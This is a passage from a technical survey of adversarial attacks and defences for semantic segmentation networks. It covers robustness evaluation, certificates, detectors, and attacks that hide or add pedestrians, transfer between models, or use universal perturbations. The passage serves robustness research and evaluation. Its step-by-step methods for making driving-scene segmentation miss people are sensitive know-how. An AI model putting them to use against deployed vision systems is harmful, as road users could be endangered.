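Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, suspected that testing with even 100 steps of PGD overestimated the robustness of these networks. They added attacks on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features before the final layers assign classes. One of these, CIRA, does not use the label map and pushes the backbone's features towards a random direction. CIRA+ gives equal weight to that goal and to the usual cross-entropy.

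The table shows their results, as mIoU in per cent, for PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03. The last column uses the most damaging of five attacks for each image.

| Training | Perturbed share of batch | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
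| PGD, 3 steps | 50% | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 100% | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 13.79 | 10.13 |
| CIRA+, 3 steps | 100% | 54.88 | 18.41 | 11.04 | 12.27 | 9.60 |

The network trained on half-perturbed batches looks more robust than the one trained only on perturbed images when tested with PGD alone, but it has almost no robustness under CIRA+. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect gradient obfuscation, which means that damaging perturbations still exist but the gradient of the output loss no longer leads to them. Their ALMAProx results fit this explanation. Even with no limit on perturbation size, the attack often failed to make networks trained on half-perturbed batches misclassify 99% of pixels, but it succeeded on those trained only on perturbed images.

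Halmosi and colleagues ran their ten attacks on 22 robust models at 8/255 in their larger study with Mohos. The SegPGD networks were not public, so they trained their own with Gu and colleagues' code. These are the PSPNet results, again as mIoU in per cent.

| Training | Perturbed share of batch | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 68.87 | 0.00 | 66.28 | 0.00 |
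| DDC-AT | 50% | 67.53 | 0.00 | 63.90 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 50% | 66.73 | 0.06 | 61.85 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD | 50% | 51.59 | 0.02 | 59.71 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 100% | 24.31 | 5.37 | 32.74 | 16.37 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 23.27 | 5.88 | 31.19 | 20.29 |

The clean scores are lower than in the original papers partly because Halmosi and colleagues did not average predictions over overlapping tiles and mirrored copies of each image. DeepLabV3 gave similar results, and none of the twelve networks trained on batches in which half the images were perturbed scored above 0.06% mIoU under attack. DDC-AT, which had earlier scored 33.8% on VOC, scored zero. The evidence against SegPGD training is less direct, because the retrained networks used the three-step PGD configuration, while Gu and colleagues got their best results with seven steps.

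Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the share of perturbed images in training is decisive. The PGD rows support this well, since the two training set-ups differed only in that share. But the networks trained only on perturbed images lost at least half of their clean mIoU, and their pixel accuracy on VOC overstates how well they perform, because 74% of VOC pixels are background. The SegPGD-trained network labelled 79.12% of all pixels correctly on clean images and 46.15% under attack, but only 38.46% and 9.06% of object pixels.

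### The SEA ensemble

Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) as a standard test. Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks included an early version with four losses. The final version has three, each with 300 steps and an automatic step size:

- The first is the masked cross-entropy described earlier.
- The second is the same loss, but with each pixel's share divided by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.
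- The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the true label. It has an upper limit, and its gradient fades to zero as a pixel becomes badly misclassified.

Each attack runs for 90 steps at twice the permitted perturbation limit and 90 at 1.5 times the limit, then clips the perturbation to the permitted limit for the last 120. Attacks that used the permitted limit throughout sometimes got stuck, and adding steps or random restarts helped less than starting with a larger limit.

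The second loss targets mIoU, which is awkward to attack because the usual calculation pools pixels from the whole test set before dividing. With TP, FP and FN for a class's true positive, false positive and false negative pixels, Croce and colleagues use the bound

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of the class's true pixels that the network labels correctly. Its average over classes is an upper limit on mIoU. This average splits into a separate contribution from each image, and an attack can lower each contribution.

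Pooling also complicates the choice of the worst case. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, it starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall score. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall score. The search stops when a full round produces no further drop, typically after five to ten rounds. This may miss the worst combination, but checking every combination is infeasible.

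SEA reduced the DDC-AT version of PSPNet to 0.1% mIoU on VOC at 2/255, a quarter of the budget the model was trained for. CosPGD, also run for 300 steps, reduced it to 3.9%. The choice of attack matters even more when a network has some real robustness. On one of Croce and colleagues' own networks, CosPGD, SegPGD and SEA gave results within a point of each other at 4/255, but at 12/255 they reduced it to 26.4%, 15.8% and 5.5% respectively.

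All three attacks in SEA follow the network's gradients, so SEA can overestimate the robustness of a defence that obfuscates those gradients. Croce and colleagues left adding a black-box attack for future work.

### Which robust networks hold up best

The strongest well-tested results come from a simple change to the initial backbone. Segmentation networks usually start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In a method called PIR-AT, Croce and colleagues start from an ImageNet classifier that has already been adversarially trained, then train the whole segmentation network with five PGD steps at 4/255. The table gives mIoU in per cent under SEA. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional backbone whose sizes include tiny and small, and UPerNet and Segmenter are segmentation designs.

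| Dataset and network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-Tiny | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-Small | 76.6 | 66.0 | 36.4 | 6.2 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-Tiny | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter with a small transformer | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

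On VOC, the ConvNeXt-Tiny network scores only two points lower on clean images than its normally trained counterpart. Training only on perturbed images therefore need not reduce performance on clean images as much as it did for Halmosi and colleagues' networks, which had older backbones, no robust starting point and a larger training budget.

Adversarial training alone is not enough to make a network robust. A model trained from an ordinary backbone for 50 epochs on VOC, with a two-step inner attack, scored 0.1% mIoU under attack at 4/255. Training for 300 epochs raised the score to 59.6%, and 50 epochs from the robust backbone reached 60.8%. With five inner steps, 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone also did about as well as 50 from a robust one, so the robust backbone mainly saves training time.

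Croce and colleagues also tried their new attack losses in the inner attack of adversarial training and found no gain over plain cross-entropy. But SegPGD training beat PGD training in Halmosi and colleagues' fully adversarial Cityscapes networks, so the inner loss may matter in some settings.

The ten-attack test largely confirmed the PIR-AT results. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 32.79% mIoU and ConvNeXt-Small kept 32.66%. The test also revealed a weakness that doesn't show up in pooled mIoU. If a network labels a bird of 10,000 pixels perfectly in one image and misses a bird of 100 pixels in another, the pooled IoU for birds is 99%, while the average over the two images is 50%. ConvNeXt-Tiny's image-by-image score fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias, in which the network still labels large objects correctly but misses small ones. Example images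 of birds fit this explanation. A driving system with this bias could miss a distant pedestrian while still labeling the road correctly.

EroSeg-AT, from January 2026, uses EroSeg as its inner attack and trains on the sum of a clean loss and an adversarial loss. Song and colleagues report these mIoU percentages at 8/255 for training with seven inner steps.

| Network and dataset | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
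|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, VOC | 71.49 | 39.88 | 26.59 |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 50.94 | 33.06 | 25.41 |
| PSPNet, VOC | 63.28 | 32.67 | 21.87 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 51.58 | 31.55 | 21.39 |

EroSeg-AT beat the four rival training methods in all of these tests, but often narrowly. On VOC with DeepLabV3, its nearest rival scored 26.01% after 20 steps. Song and colleagues used their own versions of the rival methods. Gu and colleagues had published higher scores than EroSeg-AT's after 20 steps for PSPNet trained with seven-step SegPGD. Their models scored 22.05% on VOC and 25.56% on Cityscapes, with much better clean accuracy.

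The larger doubt is that the test attack may have been too weak. Going from 10 to 20 steps cut DeepLabV3's VOC score by a third, so there's no reason to think the score had levelled off. DDC-AT's results looked similar before anyone used stronger attacks, and it was also trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Until someone runs SEA or a comparable ensemble on EroSeg-AT, the PIR-AT networks remain the better-supported choice in 2026, with about 33% to 36% mIoU on VOC at 8/255.

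### Certificates

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below a given size can change a prediction. The certificates described here measure size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1.

Randomised smoothing is one way to prove that a pixel's label will withstand small perturbations. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and gives each pixel its most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no small perturbation can change it. Because the proof relies on a sample of noisy copies, it has a small chance of error at each pixel, which adds up over a million pixels. SegCertify, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev introduced in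 2021, corrects for this so that the guarantees for all certified pixels in an image hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. It abstains on pixels where the vote is too close.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the repeated runs. They constrain every layer of a DeepLabV3-style network so that its output can never move more than L times as far as its input. If s₁ and s₂ are the two highest class scores at pixel i, and the pixel is correct, then no perturbation shorter than

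Rᵢ = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L)

can make it wrong. For pixels that are already wrong, Rᵢ is zero. To flip several pixels at once, an attacker needs a perturbation whose squared length is at least the sum of their Rᵢ² values. The method therefore sorts the pixels from weakest to strongest and adds up Rᵢ² until the total reaches ε². The number of pixels counted by then is the most that can be wrong. For example, if every pixel had an Rᵢ of 0.001, an attacker with ε = 0.1 could flip at most 10,000 of them, about 1% of a 1024 by 1024 image.

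Massena and colleagues compared the two approaches on Cityscapes images of that size, counting SegCertify's abstentions as errors. SegCertify was so slow that they ran it on only 100 images.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Constrained network, 1 run | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 60 runs | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 80 runs | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
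| 0.17 | Constrained network, 1 run | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 60 runs | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 120 runs | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify gives a better guarantee than the constrained network when it has enough runs, but it takes roughly 600 times as long. Only the constrained network is fast enough for live use.

The certified perturbations are very small. Changing every colour value of such an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 56, more than 300 times the larger radius in the table. A perturbation of length 0.17 could change a single colour value by 43 levels out of 255, but spread evenly over the image it changes each value by only about 0.02 of a level. These certificates therefore give no guarantee against attacks at 8/255.

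A network can also have high certified pixel accuracy but a weak guarantee for a small class. On endoscopy images with labeled polyps, the certification for attacks within a radius of 0.1 guaranteed only that the constrained network would miss at most 61.2% of polyp pixels, including those it missed without an attack. The method cannot be applied to standard transformers, because ordinary attention layers have no fixed limit on how much their output can change for a given change in input.

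### Detecting a perturbed image

Another option is to leave the network as it is and flag suspicious images. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, observed that a network's class probabilities tend to be more spread out in regions that an attack has corrupted. For each Cityscapes image, they average three measures of this uncertainty and the probabilities of the 19 classes over all pixels, which gives 22 numbers. A small classifier uses these to predict whether the image is clean. The researchers train one version on clean images alone and another on clean images plus examples from a single attack, which they leave out of the test.

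Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across many attacks and five segmentation networks, including transformers, apparently with the best threshold in each case. That is useful for a check that needs only one run of the network, but the check still misclassifies about one image in nine.

Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the segmentation network but cannot see the detector. An attacker who could see the detector might add its score to the attack's loss and search for a perturbation that fools both. Halmosi and colleagues raise the same objection to detectors that compare the outputs of several models or tasks, since one perturbation can fool them all.

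## Attacks with several targets at once

In this literature, a "multi-target" attack can mean one with several target pixels, several target classes or several victim networks.

- Many pixels or objects in one image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, call every pixel a target, and use the same word for the candidate boxes of an object detector.
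- Several target classes served by one attack. This is the usual meaning in image classification. *Once a MAN* (2019) defines a multi-target attack as training one network that can push an image towards any class the attacker names. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, still used the term this way in 2026. The closest recent attack on segmentation is the switchable patch that Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *SwitchPatch*.
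- Several victim models fooled by one image. *Adversarial Attacks for Image Segmentation on Multiple Lightweight Models* (2020) covers two models, and Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, cover several, including object detectors.

Nearly every segmentation attack targets many pixels at once. It is harder to change the labels of only some pixels and keep the other labels the same.

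### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues' attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats an image as thousands of separate classification problems. It runs as follows.

1. Draw a random rule that swaps every class for a different one, and use it to give each pixel n, whose true label is lₙ, a wrong label l′ₙ. All the dog pixels in an image get the same wrong label. The next image gets a new rule.
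2. Run the network and keep only the pixels that it still labels correctly. Call this set Tₘ.
3. For each of these pixels, compute the gradient that raises the score f of the wrong label and lowers the score of the true one, then add the gradients up:

rₘ = Σ(n in Tₘ) [∇f(l′ₙ) − ∇f(lₙ)]

4. Rescale the sum so that the largest change to any colour value is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale:

r′ₘ = 0.5 · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞

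5. Add r′ₘ to the image and go back to step 2. Stop when no correctly labelled pixels remain, or after 200 rounds.

Unlike PGD, DAG keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values, not just their signs, and it has no perturbation budget. Rony and colleagues describe it as a greedy method that adds up gradients until enough pixels are wrong, without trying to keep the total small. Even so, the root-mean-square colour change per pixel was below one brightness level. The attack took 32 rounds on average on an FCN built on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 54 on one built on VGG.

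DAG drops a pixel from its loss sum as soon as the model mislabels it, even if the wrong label isn't the assigned one. Xie and colleagues show images whose output follows a chosen pattern, but this stopping rule doesn't guarantee that result. DAG is therefore best thought of as an untargeted attack that uses the assigned labels to guide the perturbation.

On 736 Pascal VOC images, DAG cut the AlexNet network's mIoU from 48.04% to 3.98% and the VGG network's from 65.49% to 4.09%. The remaining mIoU may come almost entirely from the background class, because Xie and colleagues, for simplicity, did not attack pixels whose true class was background. With 21 classes, a background IoU of 85% would by itself give an mIoU of 4.0%. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation made it harmless (the VGG network's mIoU was 65.47%), so the damage comes from the pattern of the noise, not the amount.

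The next table shows how well the perturbations transferred, measured by mIoU in per cent. The two "retrained" networks have the same architecture as the networks next to them in the table but were trained on a slightly larger dataset.

| Perturbation made on | AlexNet FCN | AlexNet FCN, retrained | VGG FCN | VGG FCN, retrained | VGG DeepLab | ResNet-101 DeepLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.04 | 48.92 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
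| AlexNet FCN | 3.98 | 7.94 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| VGG FCN | 46.21 | 47.38 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Sum of both | 4.83 | 8.55 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

Transfer depends mostly on the backbone. The VGG perturbation greatly lowered the score of a DeepLab network that also uses VGG, but lowered the score of the one that uses ResNet-101 by only two points. Xie and colleagues recommend summing perturbations from different networks to attack an unknown network. Their evidence for segmentation is thin, since summing lowered the ResNet-101 network's score by less than one additional point. Summing worked much better for fooling two known networks with the same image.

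### Building a believable false map

To hide a pedestrian, an attacker needs a false label map that looks like an ordinary street, which DAG's random labels don't give.

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) build a target map from the network's prediction on the clean image. Every pixel that the network labels as a person gets the class of the nearest pixel that isn't a person, so someone standing in front of a wall becomes wall and their feet become sidewalk. All other pixels keep their predicted label. The attack then uses a targeted, iterated gradient-sign method to change the image so that the network's prediction moves towards this map. With a budget of 10 brightness levels, this takes about a dozen steps of one level each.

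Fischer and colleagues tested this on an FCN with an mIoU of 55.5%, using Cityscapes images shrunk to 1024 by 512 pixels. At a budget of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others. A person pixel counted as hidden if its label changed at all, which is a looser measure than an attack success rate that requires a particular label. Universal perturbations that hide pedestrians can target the same kind of map but have to work on many images.

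In *Fast Category-Hidden Adversarial Attack Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) describe two drawbacks of copying the nearest class. It is slow, because the attacker has to search for a neighbour for every hidden pixel. It also fails on large regions. When the researchers hid buildings in Cityscapes scenes, small patches of "person" next to the buildings grew to many times their size, which made the output less believable.

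Their two alternatives to the nearest-neighbour search use the class scores. The dot-based method takes the hidden class's score at each pixel and adds it to the highest-scoring other class there. The line-based method moves the hidden class's scores across a whole row of pixels to the other class with the highest total in that row. It relies on street scenes being fairly uniform from left to right. Building one map for a 256 by 256 image took 0.394 seconds with the nearest-neighbour search, 0.075 with the dot-based method and 0.006 with the line-based one.

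The new maps also made the attack easier when the steps were small. On a U-Net trained on five VOC classes, the attack took 32 steps on average with the nearest-neighbour map and 14 with the dot-based map, which also led to a third of the mean squared noise. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the nearest-neighbour map setting complete certainty as the target at every pixel, so that the attack also acts on pixels that already have the right label. Score-based maps leave those pixels at their original scores. With steps ten times as large, the advantage in noise almost disappeared.

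The Cityscapes results don't support their conclusion that the new methods are always better. For hiding people, the nearest-neighbour map produced the least noise of the three, and the dot-based attack was slightly slower overall. The new methods were clearly faster for vehicles and buildings, where the regions are large, but even there the dot-based map tended to leave holes and broken edges.

The same techniques can add objects. In one example from *The Attack Generator* (2019), a perturbation with a budget of 15 enlarges the pedestrian regions in the output of the segmentation network ICNet.

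### Hiding, adding and moving people

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, train a network to write the perturbations. Once it is trained, each new image takes one run of this generator instead of a fresh optimisation. They defined three attacks on people and riders:

- Vanishing into the context gives each person pixel the network's second-likeliest class. This is close to Zhu and colleagues' dot-based rule, and Chen and colleagues chose it because finding neighbours was too slow.
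- Embedding fake labels pastes a person-shaped mask from another source into the label map.
- Displacing objects removes the real people and adds fake ones somewhere else.

During training, the generator takes an image and produces a perturbation of at most 10 brightness levels. The fixed victim network then labels the perturbed image, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its output and the false map. A second output of the generator, the regulariser, is trained to segment the original image correctly. The idea is that a network has to locate people before it can hide them, and that both tasks need the same spatial features. The regulariser's loss has a weight of only 0.01, but removing the regulariser lowered the share of person pixels that vanished from 74.71% to 62.87% on Cityscapes, from 66.56% to 54.88% on BDD100K and from 68.39% to 59.98% on Mapillary Vistas, a large and varied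 street-scene dataset.

The table gives two percentages for each attack on an FCN. "Changed" is the share of targeted pixels that changed to the intended label, and "kept" is the share of all other pixels that kept their labels.

| Attack | Cityscapes, changed | Cityscapes, kept | BDD100K, changed | BDD100K, kept | Mapillary, changed | Mapillary, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 74.71 | 91.40 | 66.56 | 97.09 | 68.39 | 96.41 |
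| Embedding | 91.27 | 92.76 | 68.69 | 92.46 | 78.67 | 88.62 |
| Displacing | 67.73 | 88.74 | 66.54 | 90.58 | 56.07 | 85.42 |

These figures come from a generator 4% the size of the victim network. A generator twice the victim's size made over 96% of the targeted pixels vanish on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues give no preservation rate for the larger generator, so it may have done more damage outside the targeted pixels.

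That large generator also worked on FCNs trained on other datasets. It was trained on Cityscapes but scored 95.44% against an FCN trained on BDD100K and 92.96% against one trained on Mapillary. Changing the victim's backbone also seemed to make little difference. A generator trained against DeepLabV3+ with a small MobileNet backbone scored 89.16% for vanishing on the ResNet-101 version, compared with 89.92% for a generator trained against that version. This would be far better transfer than DAG's, but the results include only an "overall" success rate. If that rate counts preserved pixels, it could be high even when most of the people are still visible.

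### Changing some pixels and keeping the rest

An attack with a preservation rate above 90% can still change many pixels by accident, because the rate applies to nearly the whole picture. If people fill 2% of a street scene, Chen and colleagues' vanishing attack on Cityscapes would relabel 1.5% of the image on purpose and 8.4% by accident. At Fischer and colleagues' rates, the intended changes would cover at least 1.7% of the image and the accidental ones at most 2.9%, so even the better attack could disturb more pixels than it hides. A hole in the road would be easier to notice than scattered errors along object edges, which look like ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues call their attacks stealthy, but did not test whether a person or a detector would spot them.

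Fischer and colleagues did better on both measures with the same noise limit and a similar victim model. This is probably because they optimised each perturbation for its own image, while Chen and colleagues' small generator produced each one in a single pass. The comparison is rough because Fischer and colleagues counted any change of label as a success and did not attack riders.

The two goals seem to compete in the vanishing attack, which has its highest success rate and its lowest preservation rate on Cityscapes, out of the three datasets. But on Cityscapes, both rates are higher for embedding than for vanishing, and lowest for displacing. The difficulty of producing the false map therefore also matters, and a harder map can lower both rates.

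Fischer and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping only the part of their finished perturbations that fell on the people. This preserved the background better, but it hid fewer person pixels at small perturbation budgets. At larger budgets the success rate recovered. The noise on the surroundings therefore helps to hide a person, but an attacker can partly replace it by changing the person's pixels more.

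An attacker can also set the balance by weighting pixels in the loss. Chen and colleagues weight every pixel equally, whether or not its label should change. Jiang and colleagues give pixels in the attacked region a weight of 0.9 and all others 0.2. Measuring both rates over a range of such weights would show the trade-off properly.

### One patch with two false labels

Jiang and colleagues' patch stays the same, but its effect depends on a trigger such as a traffic cone placed nearby. In their example images, the network labels a traffic sign as building or traffic light, depending on whether the trigger is present. A backdoor with selectable victim classes offers a similar choice, but requires tampering with the training data. Here the attacker optimises the patch against a finished network by adding two losses:

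L = L₁(image with patch, y₁) + λ · L₂(image with patch and trigger, y₂)

The attacker wants label y₁ without the trigger and label y₂ with it. A patch must achieve both, so it has to lie in the overlap between the two sets of solutions. Each further goal can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it, so Jiang and colleagues expect the attack to get harder as goals are added.

Jiang and colleagues count a segmentation attack as successful only if the network gives the intended label both with and without the trigger, and the overlap score inside the attacked region changes by at least 0.5. When both labels were false, the success rate was 88.2% to 95.9% for DeepLabV3, SegFormer and SETR (another transformer) on Cityscapes and BDD100K. When the patch was harmless until the trigger appeared, the rate was 90.2% to 95.2%, so adding a second false label made little difference. On object detectors,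 the rate with two false outputs was only 41.6% to 54.9%. They attribute the difference to segmentation networks using more of the surroundings to label each pixel, which fits Nakka and Salzmann's results on indirect attacks.

The exact figures need some caution because 4 of the 18 joint rates are higher than one of the single rates beside them, by up to about two points. This should be impossible, since any image that passes both conditions also passes each one. The segmentation tests used only digital images, and Jiang and colleagues switched to object detection for the physical tests with a separate trigger. The success measure covers only the attacked region, so it doesn't show how well the attack preserves predictions for the rest of the scene.

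### Fooling several networks with one image

Adversarial examples transferred poorly between backbones in Xie and colleagues' tests, which is a problem for anyone attacking an unknown network. In the 2020 work on lightweight models, examples made for one of two small segmentation networks also did not transfer to the other, which suggests that each network has its own weaknesses. Training a perturbation on both networks together made both mislabel most of the pixels in the attacked area. But this was a white-box attack on each network, so it shows that one image can exploit the weaknesses of both, but not that the attack would work on a third network.

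*SegTrans* (2025) and *FSPGD* (2025) both try to improve transfer from a single surrogate, or stand-in network. According to *SegTrans*, attacks transfer poorly because segmentation networks use context to correct objects that an attack has mislabelled, and because perturbations tend to rely too heavily on features peculiar to the surrogate. It therefore bases the attack on parts of the scene's content instead of the whole. *FSPGD* reports better transfer with an attack based on feature similarity, in tests that included PSPNet, DeepLabV3, SegFormer and Mask2Former, a newer transformer-based design.

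Cai and colleagues use several surrogates and a little feedback from the victim. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

x* = argmin over x of Σᵢ αᵢ · Lᵢ(fᵢ(x), y*)

The starting weights αᵢ are inversely proportional to each surrogate's loss, so that no single model dominates. This matters a lot for object detectors, whose losses can differ by a factor of 60, and much less for segmentation networks. The attacker then tries the image on the victim, raises or lowers one weight, recomputes the image and keeps whichever weight gives the lowest victim loss. Twenty such queries are enough, whereas conventional query attacks need hundreds or thousands. If the victim's loss is the usual cross-entropy, however, the attacker needs the victim's class probabilities, not just its label map.

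In the targeted test, the attack tried to change the class that filled most of a Cityscapes image, usually road or building, into the class with the lowest predicted probability there. The table gives the share of pixels in that region that took the target label, with a budget of 8. The numbers 50 and 101 are the depths of the ResNet backbones, and all the surrogates used ResNet-50.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet-50 | DeepLabV3-50 | PSPNet-101 | DeepLabV3-101 |
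|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 39.15% | 35.02% | 10.21% | 7.58% |
| 5 | 0 | 52.24% | 51.75% | 23.88% | 16.08% |
| 2 | 20 | 83.97% | 82.70% | 51.80% | 46.95% |
| 5 | 20 | 92.91% | 88.95% | 69.09% | 69.65% |

The backbone matters here, as it did for DAG, even though the two ResNets differ only in depth. Queries helped more than extra surrogates. The attack did far better with two surrogates and 20 queries than with five surrogates and no queries.

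Untargeted attacks transferred much more easily. With six surrogates and no queries, Cai and colleagues cut the mIoU of the same four victims from 77–79% to 3.6–4.9%. An attacker can therefore ruin an unknown network's output without feedback, but needs feedback to force a particular label. Cai and colleagues did not report what happened to the pixels outside the attacked region, and changing a road to its least likely class does not test whether the attack can produce a believable map.

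One image can also fool models that do different jobs. Xie and colleagues added up four perturbations, one made on each of four known networks (two object detectors and two FCNs). The sum cut the FCNs to 4.51% and 5.09% mIoU and both detectors to below 6% mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detection. Cai and colleagues attacked two unknown networks, the detector RetinaNet and a PSPNet, using two detectors and two segmentation networks as surrogates. The targeted attack succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on both tasks at a budget of 10, and more than 80% at a budget of 20. Perturbations made only on detectors had little effect on the PSPNet, and those made only on segmentation networks had almost none on RetinaNet. A vehicle that checks its segmentation against a separate detector would thus gain some protection from an attacker who prepared for only one of them, but much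 less from one who prepared for both.

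## One perturbation for many images and models

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of noise that the attacker computes in advance and can add to any image, without knowing what the camera will see or running an optimisation while it records. It was not obvious that such patterns exist for segmentation, because neighbouring labels depend on overlapping parts of the image, so the attacker can't choose the noise for each label separately. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found two kinds. One made the model output the same false scene for almost any street image, and the other hid most pedestrians from the output.

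### Averaging the gradient over a training set

The method extends the targeted sign-gradient attack from one image to a set of m training images.

1. Choose a target label map yₖ for each training image xₖ.
2. Add the current pattern Ξ to every image, compute the gradient of the targeted loss for each, and average the gradients.
3. Move every colour value of Ξ by one brightness level, in the direction that lowers the average loss.
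4. Clip every value of Ξ to the range from −ε to ε, and return to step 2.

Ξₙ₊₁ = clip(Ξₙ − α · sign((1/m) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(xₖ + Ξₙ, yₖ)))

Here α is 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attack runs for 60 rounds. The loss excludes pixels that already have the target label with over 75% confidence, so that they don't interfere with changing the labels of the others. The method needs the network's gradients but no true labels, so any collection of similar photographs can be used.

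Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, an early fully convolutional network. It had a mean IoU of 64.8% on Cityscapes images shrunk to 1024 by 512 pixels. In the first experiment, the target for every image was the label map of one arbitrarily chosen Cityscapes scene. They computed the perturbation on all 2,975 training images and tested it on the validation images. The table gives the share of pixels that the network labeled as in the target scene.

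| ε | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% |

The pattern works almost as well on new images as on the training images. But Metzen and colleagues do not report how closely the network's predictions matched the false scene before the attack. Cityscapes images tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so some of the 60.9% match at ε = 2 is probably due to ordinary resemblance between streets. The rise to 96.3% is better evidence of the attack's effect, because the false scene was the same at every ε.

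At ε = 20 the noise visibly resembles the false scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. Given only the noise, the network also produces an output much like the target. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits the network's normally useful tolerance of changes in contrast, so the faint outlines of a false street can outweigh the much stronger outlines of the real one.

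### Hiding pedestrians in any scene

A fixed false scene might fool someone watching a stationary security camera, but it would look wrong from a moving car. For the second experiment, Metzen and colleagues therefore used the same kind of nearest-neighbour target map as Fischer and colleagues, which replaces only the people in the network's own prediction. The loss has a weight ω that sets the balance between hiding people and preserving everything else:

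L = (1/N) · [ω · Σ(person pixels) ℓᵢ + (1 − ω) · Σ(other pixels) ℓᵢ]

N is the number of pixels and ℓᵢ is the targeted loss at pixel i. The next table shows the effect of ω on validation images at ε = 10. "Hidden" is the share of predicted person pixels that changed to any other class, and "preserved" is the share of other pixels that kept their predicted label.

| ω | Hidden | Preserved |
|---|---|---|
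| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Without weighting, the attack mostly preserves the background, because people fill so little of the picture. Metzen and colleagues set ω to 0.9999, which makes one person pixel count as much as 9,999 background pixels. The small number of person pixels doesn't fully explain this choice, since if people fill 2% of a scene, an ω of 0.98 is enough to give the two groups equal total weight. Another reason is probably that noise strong enough to hide people wherever they stand also disturbs the background, so the loss from the background grows as the attack proceeds.

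The damage to the background is large. If people fill 2% of the scene, the attack at ω = 0.9999 would relabel 1.8% of the picture as intended and another 13.7% unintentionally. Metzen and colleagues concede that the uneven output would probably look suspicious on closer inspection. Fischer and colleagues' image-specific attack preserved much more of the background at a similar budget.

The universal pattern can also overfit. A full-size pattern has almost 1.6 million adjustable colour values, and only 1,700 of the training images contain pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues therefore optimised a 512-by-512-pixel square and repeated it to fill the image, which halves the number of values. Smaller tiles hid more people in new images but preserved less of the background. Training the pattern on more images also hid more people.

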